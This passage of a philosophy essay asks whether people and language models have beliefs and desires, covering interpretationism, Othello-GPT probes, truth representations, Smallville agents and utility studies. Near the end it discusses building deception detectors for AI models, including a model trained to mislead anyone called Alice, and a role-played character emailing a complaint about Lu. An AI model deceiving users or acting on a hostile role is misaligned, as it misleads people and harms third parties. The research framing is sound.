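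Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concentrated on preferences because, to apply charity, an interpreter needs to know Karla's evidence and what she believed before she had it, and both seem to be facts about her mind. Elliott answers that Lewis defines experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all at once, by their relations to each other and to physical causes and effects, so none of them has to be defined before the others. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't tell us which of Karla's columns to choose. Lewis expected the principles of fit to leave a great deal open, and he only sketched the principles of humanity. In this case they may be enough, since anyone who knows the two cities' winters should think snow more likely in Copenhagen.

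### Karl's goals and Karl's mistakes

The umbrella puzzle assumes that the walker is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat any explanation of someone's behaviour as having two parts, a goal and a way of getting from the goal to action. We would say that Max wants to win at chess and tends to overlook knights. But other pairs also fit everything he does:

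- He wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants *not* to make those moves, and he is so irrational that he always does the opposite of what would serve him.
- He wants nothing, and he follows a fixed routine.

His dismay at losing his queen doesn't help, because it is more behaviour, and we can say that he also wanted to act dismayed.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject these explanations as less simple than ours, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. A program that expressed our explanation would contain everything needed to work out Max's moves, so a program that only produced his moves need be hardly any longer. A few more lines would add that he wants to make those moves. The silly explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible one, and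 it may well be shorter, because it doesn't have to distinguish Max's goal from his failings. To prefer the sensible explanation, we need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and we can't get these from behaviour and simplicity.

Lewis can accept the theorem, since he never planned to rely on behaviour and simplicity alone. The principles of humanity are the kind of further assumption it requires. They count against attributing to Max a basic desire to make one arbitrary list of chess moves, which is about as intelligible as a craving for mud. Lewis can also use facts about Max's internal states. If Max is in the states that accompany wanting to win in most players, that is evidence about his goal that doesn't come from his moves.

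Piper's complaint about finding a desire behind every act applies here too, since the rationalization principle, taken alone, fits any behaviour. Whenever Karl's arm goes up, we can say that he wanted it to. Lewis would reply that his theory combines a definition with an empirical claim. By definition, a system counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits *all* the principles. The empirical claim is that human beings have such a system, which is so well confirmed that we take it for granted but could have been false. If a man's limbs jerked about with no relation to anything he had seen or heard, we could invent a desire for each jerk, but we couldn't explain them all by a steady set of ordinary desires and beliefs that suited his evidence.

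This answers the charge that the theory is empty, but it does not answer Piper's point about duty. Because Clara drives to her neighbour's house in the rain, the theory will assign a high utility to her keeping her promise, but that utility may reflect a sense of duty as easily as a desire in the narrow sense.

### The next emerald

Buchanan and Dogramaci object to the whole project. They argue that beliefs and desires can't depend on rationality in the way the theory requires, whether a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational belief (*permissivism*) or never does (*uniqueness*).

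Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. If this evidence allows him either to believe that the next emerald will be green or to withhold judgement, then a bold Karl could believe it and a cautious Karl could withhold judgement. Both go looking for the next emerald. The bold Karl is looking forward to a green one, while the cautious Karl goes partly because it might be blue, which he would love as well. They have the same evidence, act alike and are perfectly rational, so in this case evidence, action and rationality don't settle what Karl believes.

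Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that the two Karls might even have the same desires and still act alike in every situation, which is hard to accept. Suppose the bold Karl's credence in green is 0.9 and the cautious Karl's is 0.6, and we offer each a bet that wins £1 if the emerald is green and loses £3 if it isn't. If both simply want as much money as possible, the bet is worth 60p to the bold Karl and minus 60p to the cautious one, so only the bold one should take it. To make them act alike, we would have to adjust their desires, for instance by having the cautious Karl care less about money if the emerald isn't green. This is the same as the umbrella trick, and Buchanan and Dogramaci's more general argument relies on something like it.

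Lewis has another way to tell the two Karls apart, because he came to identify beliefs with inner states according to their typical roles in a population. The bold Karl may be in a state that usually makes people predict green and be surprised by blue, even if some quirk of his desires hides its effects in him. Buchanan and Dogramaci don't consider this reply because their target is a theory that allows only evidence and dispositions to act. They could insist that the two Karls are also alike inside. But they are hopeful about physicalism, and a physicalist shouldn't expect two physically identical men in identical surroundings to have different beliefs about emeralds.

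Now suppose that uniqueness is true, so that Karl's evidence determines which beliefs would be rational for him. To make him as rational as possible, we should attribute exactly those beliefs to him, along with whatever desires make his actions rational given those beliefs. Karl would then come out perfectly rational, but so would Max. We would have to conclude that Max believed the knight attacked his queen, because his eyes were on the knight, and that he wanted to lose the queen, because he left it there.

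Buchanan and Dogramaci rightly call this kind of result absurd. The theorist could avoid it by counting many desires as unreasonable no matter what else a person thinks, but Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are more than a few such desires, and a taste for green emeralds certainly isn't one of them. Elliott answers that Lewis never wanted Karl to be as rational as possible. According to common sense, people miss things they are looking straight at, so an interpretation on which Max overlooks the knight can be better than one on which he never errs. This saves Lewis from the absurd result, although it may not save Williams. But it makes the theory depend on common-sense views about which mistakes people make, and Lewis stated almost none of these.

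### Starting from experience

In the version of the theory that Adam Pautz set out in 2021, the interpreter starts with Karl's conscious experiences as well as the physical facts, and these experiences are already about things. Seeing a tomato gives Karl a reason to believe that something red and round is in front of him. Buchanan and Dogramaci report that Pautz also thinks that being in pain makes it rational to want the pain to stop, so experience limits what Karl can reasonably desire as well as what he can reasonably believe. Pautz intends this to cover the beliefs and desires that someone could have if he had lived alone on an island all his life. More sophisticated ones, such as beliefs about scientific theories, may need a language.

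This deals with part of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's complaint about charity, because the interpreter no longer has to work out what Karl's evidence is. She still has to know what he believed before he had it. Karl's experiences also don't settle how much he wants a green emerald, since no pain is involved and it isn't irrational to prefer blue. And Pautz has changed the question, because Lewis wanted to derive all of Karl's mind from physical facts, while Pautz takes part of it as given and uses that part, together with the physical facts, to derive the rest.

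Elliott argues on Lewis's behalf that we don't need to take experiences as given. Round things typically cause the experience of seeing something round, and that experience typically causes people to believe that something round is there. If round things caused a state in Karl's kind that never affected what anyone believed or did about those things, that state would be a poor candidate for the experience of seeing something round. So beliefs and experiences help to fix each other's content.

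Pautz could reply with a case like that of Ines, who wore colour-inverting lenses. After years on Inverted Earth, yellow skies cause the same words and actions in her as in the natives, but the sky looks different to her. If that is possible, causes and effects don't capture everything about her experience. They might still capture her beliefs. She and the natives would agree about the colour of the sky, match the same paints to it and correct the same mistakes, which is good evidence that they all believe it is yellow.

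## Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires at all. In Karl's case, the puzzle was only which ones he had. A *large language model* is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making a prediction, adding the result to the text, and predicting again. Developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

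If someone tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is true of Lu, it will probably answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Whether the chatbot believes that Lu is a professor depends a good deal on one's theory of belief.

### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald consider the view that a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does, and has no beliefs or desires. A photocopied biography still refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain leads from the copy back to the biographer. They think this view can also explain many new sentences. If a program replaced "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the resulting sentence would be false and perhaps new, but it would still mean something because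 its words and structure both come from human writing.

New names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The argument from this case runs as follows:

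1. In the model's text, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
2. Nobody had used the name for Robespierre before, so the model didn't copy its reference from human text.
3. No other human intention explains the reference.
4. On standard theories, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to.
5. So there is some evidence that the model has intentions.

The third step needs the most argument. The people who rated the model's answers might have supplied the intention, but models that weren't trained on such ratings seem able to do the task too. The user might have supplied it by intending the name to stand for whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a program had produced the prompt by stringing words together at random. This is doubtful, since they hold that a sentence formed by chance, such as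 one the wind leaves in sand, is meaningless, and it isn't obvious that a reply to a meaningless prompt refers to anyone. They think the best alternative is that readers give the name its meaning. But then a frog that croaked only before wet days, and whose croak sounded like "rain", might count as speaking English.

One can also reject the first step and say that the new name means nothing, even though the rest of the text is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. Its drawback is that an apparently informative paragraph about Robespierre is then not about him.

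They also make a more general argument from interpretationism, on which the model has beliefs if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate, covers many circumstances and is easy to use. Suppose the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. If we credit it with believing this, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. We could not realistically calculate the same answer from the network's internal numbers. If the model's answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, the explanation would fail.

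But we could explain the model's output just as easily by saying that it writes what someone who believed Lu was a professor would probably write. This predicts the office hours and the office in Cambridge equally well, but attributes the belief to an imagined writer instead of to the model. Interpretationists need a reason to prefer their explanation to this one.

### A party in Smallville

*Language agents* are stronger candidates for having desires. These programs combine a language model with a memory and a way of acting. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) takes its main example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using gpt-3.5-turbo. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans. The language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them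 and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise in response to events.

One resident started with the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited others, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into its plans. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to meet this condition. Interpretationists can add that the goal of a party unifies a long day of conversations that would otherwise have little to connect them. Even Fodor's theory seems to apply, because sentences in the file have truth conditions and cause the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent's "language of thought is English".

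Some theories give a different answer because they tie belief and desire to conscious experience. Schwitzgebel holds that the typical profile of a belief includes conscious experiences, so an agent without any would be at best a borderline believer. Similarly, if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in the prospect of it, an agent that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a desire to do her duty could motivate someone without giving her any pleasure.

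The argument's weakest premise on the dispositional side is that the agents' dispositions are steady enough. Park and colleagues report that five of the twelve residents invited to the party came. Four of those who stayed away said they were interested but hadn't planned to go. People also miss events that interest them, but they show what they want in many other ways, few of which are available to the agents in Smallville.

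The appeal to Fodor is weakest on content. The file is about a party because English speakers use the word "party" for parties, so its intentionality may only be derived, like that of Owen's shopping list. A defender has to show that, for the agent, the sentences would be about a party even if nobody else could read them.

### Choices that fit a utility function

If a system has desires of the kind decision theory describes, its choices should fit a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), on models that included GPT-4o, from 2024. They drew up 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is:

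$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $x$. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model chooses a holiday over a bicycle 84 per cent of the time, and a bicycle over a book equally often. Each gap in utility is then about 1, so the gap between the holiday and the book is about 2, and the model should choose the holiday over the book about 98 per cent of the time. If it usually chose the book over the holiday, no set of utilities would fit its choices.

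A utility function fitted the larger models' choices well. These models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a holiday to a bicycle, the bicycle to a book, and the book to the holiday. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute such results in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' answers to questions about values often changed with the layout of the question. When they repeated the comparison of lives and allowed GPT-4o to say it was indifferent, it usually did. A forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a strong desire. If Nadia had to choose between her two roads a hundred times and always said "shore" to save trouble, the formula would assign the shore road a much higher utility, although she likes the roads equally.

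Consistency also isn't enough for desire. A website that sorts flights by price never gives a circular ranking, but it doesn't want anyone to fly cheaply. A model's rankings would show that it has desires only if they also guided what it does when nobody is asking it to rank things.

### Finding a board inside a network

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that to have beliefs and desires, a system needs both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations. Their main example is a model that plays Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs.

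Li and colleagues (2023) trained this model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. To find out how, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate program whose only input was the numbers computed inside the model. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

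That doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board, because the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the model's internal states and computed the position from it. To test this, the researchers altered the internal states that seemed to record a disc's colour. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered position, even when no legal game could have led to it. Memorising games wouldn't explain this. Nor would it explain why a model that had seen no games starting with one of Othello's four possible opening moves played those games just as well. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT also relies on a collection of rules of thumb.

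Theories of representation differ in what they require, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main requirements of each:

| Internal states must | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Carry information about the world | Probes can read the locations of cities and the dates of events from Llama 2 models (2023) |
| Help to cause what the system does | Altering Othello-GPT's board changes its moves |
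| Support recognisable reasoning | In deciding whether something is a mop, GPT-4 (2023) gives more weight to its shape and use than to its maker's purpose, as people do |
| Mirror the structure of what they represent | Shown how to write reds as numbers, GPT-3 (2020) could do the same for blues |
| Result from something like natural selection | Training keeps whatever improves the model's predictions |

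But a representation needn't be a belief. Maya represents her cups as full of tea without believing they are. Researchers have therefore looked for an internal difference between what a model takes to be true and what it doesn't. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that such probes, when trained on affirmative statements, failed on negative ones.

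Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two patterns in models of 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 8B. One tracks truth in general. The other tracks truth in affirmative statements but reverses in negative ones. Write truth as +1 and falsity as −1, and likewise +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negative one. The reversing pattern records the product of the two numbers:

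| Statement | Truth | Form | Reversing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The reversing pattern can't be distinguished from truth on the first two rows, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn the wrong pattern. By altering models' internal states, Marks and Tegmark (2024) got the models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than probing alone that a model uses what the probe finds.

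### Are the dispositions stable?

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, though they find some suggestive evidence in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't, but it asked for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. More recent coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write programs, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting the program to work.

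It seems that the agent could have beliefs and desires even though its goal comes from the user's instructions and each session usually begins with no memory of the last. Clara also helped her neighbour because he asked her to, and a patient who forgets everything overnight still has beliefs during the day. A worse problem is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. If a model defends or attacks a claim depending on how the question begins, it is hard to say what it believes.

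One reply is that each conversation produces a new agent. An instance playing chess tries to win, and its beliefs and desires need only be stable until the game ends. Another reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers. On that view, inconsistent answers are a sign of lying rather than of having no beliefs. This could be true, but it would need independent support, because lying could explain away any inconsistency.

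Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about human behaviour.

### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' words mean nothing because models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, concluding that the model probably has an intention because its new name has a meaning.

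The argument begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to be talking about that. On that reading, her sentence is true. But she seems to have said something false, because she was talking about an animal. So her intention helps determine what "bat" means in her sentence.

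Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else. Speaking English requires some grasp of its conventions and an intention to say something in particular. These attitudes needn't be conscious. Sita uses the word "bat" for two concepts, and it is enough that one of them was part of the belief that led her to speak.

They think a model has nothing equivalent. It splits text into numbered pieces called *tokens* and gives each token a list of numbers, or *vector*. The letters b-a-t get the same vector whether they stand for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Training then teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn to predict the structure of proteins, and nothing in the vectors indicates whether they stand for words or amino acids.

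The point about vectors holds only at the start of the process. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the model repeatedly updates each token's vector using the tokens before it. After a few layers, the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the vector for "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This looks quite like Sita's internal state, which distinguished the two meanings and helped to explain her words.

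Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the updated vectors are still only numbers, which one could interpret in endlessly many ways. But the same is true of the firing rates of Sita's neurons. Whatever makes her neural states about bats, whether their causes or their effects on her behaviour, might also make some of a model's states about bats. The model does differ from Sita in that its links to actual bats run through other people's writing.

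Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model's causal links to people's use of a name are enough for the model to refer with it. Suppose Lucy has read on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is false, and it is all she has heard about him, but when she repeats it she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also gets its names from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, since she might instead have given it to her pet aardvark. They add that millions of men are called Muhammad, so a model's causal links to its training text don't settle which of them it is referring to.

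They also reject the comparison with a photocopier. Suppose a community's language had the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would write exactly what our models write, so models respond to patterns and not to meanings. This is a good challenge, but people who used "bat" for apples would hardly write as often as we do that bats sleep upside down in caves. The patterns in our texts depend partly on what our words mean and on what the world is like.

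If models' outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the most informative interpretation. Someone might do the same with an ant's trail that happened to spell an English sentence. But the trail would be a fluke, whereas a model answers thousands of questions sensibly. Even if its outputs are meaningless, a model could still have some beliefs, since a person who recites French phonetically may not mean anything by it but still has a mind.

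### Reading attitudes from the inside

David Chalmers (2025) calls the project of finding attitudes in a model's workings *propositional interpretability*. Its ideal is *thought logging*, a running record of everything the system believes, wants or supposes. In the conversation about Lu, one entry might record the model's credence that Lu is a professor, and another its goal of answering the question. The log has to distinguish believing that Lu is a professor from doubting or imagining it, so finding internal states for "Lu" and "professor" wouldn't be enough.

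In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes can't draw such distinctions on their own. Researchers decide in advance what a probe should detect, and this affects what they find. In Othello-GPT, for example, the results depend heavily on whether researchers label discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. A probe for truth might instead have detected what experts widely believe, since the two mostly coincide in the training examples.

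Their main worry is that a model might *accept* things without believing them. A barrister may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and build her case on it, while privately doubting it. Inside a model, acceptance might look just like belief. Belief responds to evidence and not to what is at stake, so we can tell the two apart in a person by changing the stakes. If the barrister had to bet her house on her client's innocence, she would stop acting as if it were certain.

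Intentions raise the same difficulty. Researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, wrote rhyming verse, it activated candidate rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to them, which looks like a plan. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams argues that such states meet some but not all of Bratman's conditions for intention. To test whether the plan resists reconsideration, as an intention should, researchers would have to offer the model a slightly better rhyme halfway through the line and see whether it switched rhymes.

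Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour in many settings and also use tools that look inside the model. They are right that a probe alone can't show that a state is a belief. But behaviour left several interpretations of Karl open, and Block's table of conversations behaves well without any thinking. The Othello experiment suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers could alter the state that seems to record that Lu is a professor, then check whether the model's answers changed in the right way across many questions, with both low and high stakes.

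### Whose beliefs are they?

A chatbot that has just described Lu's career can, if asked, speak as Lu's bitterest rival and insist that Lu is a fraud. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that such systems are always playing some character, including the helpful assistant. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot claims to have thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names it. If the player makes it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. It seems that it never had a particular object in mind. (A chatbot that first wrote its choice in a private note would be different.)

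*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows why it matters in practice whether language models have beliefs and desires. Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They often get the deceptive ones by putting a model in a story that encourages lying, but it isn't clear whether the model is then trying to mislead anyone or just following an instruction to play a liar.

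The deception may also be just a habit. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without thinking about what its owner believes. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. Suppose a model answers in one conversation that Lu is a professor. In another, the prompt describes Lu's retirement party, and the model answers that Lu isn't a professor. The second answer contradicts the first, but it may be honest given the prompt. Smith and colleagues found that some apparent lies are better understood this way.

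Calling all this role-play may presuppose beliefs. On Langland-Hassan's account, Maya can pretend that her cups are full only because she believes that they are empty. If a model literally plays Lu's rival, something must have beliefs apart from the role. If nothing does, "role-play" is a metaphor, and the rival's beliefs, like Hamlet's, exist only in the fiction. Unlike Hamlet, though, the rival could affect the real world, because a model with access to an email account could send a complaint to Lu's university. The rival's beliefs would help us predict that. For an interpretationist, this is a reason to attribute the beliefs to the character in that conversation rather than to the network, which can produce Lu's admirers just as easily.

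A representationalist could instead look for something that stays the same across characters. Suppose a model is playing someone who thinks the earth is flat. If the internal pattern that tracks truth still marked "The earth is round" as true, and altering that pattern still affected the model's behavior outside the role, there would be some reason to say the network believes the earth is round while its character doesn't. If the pattern changed along with the character, the representationalist would find only the character's belief.
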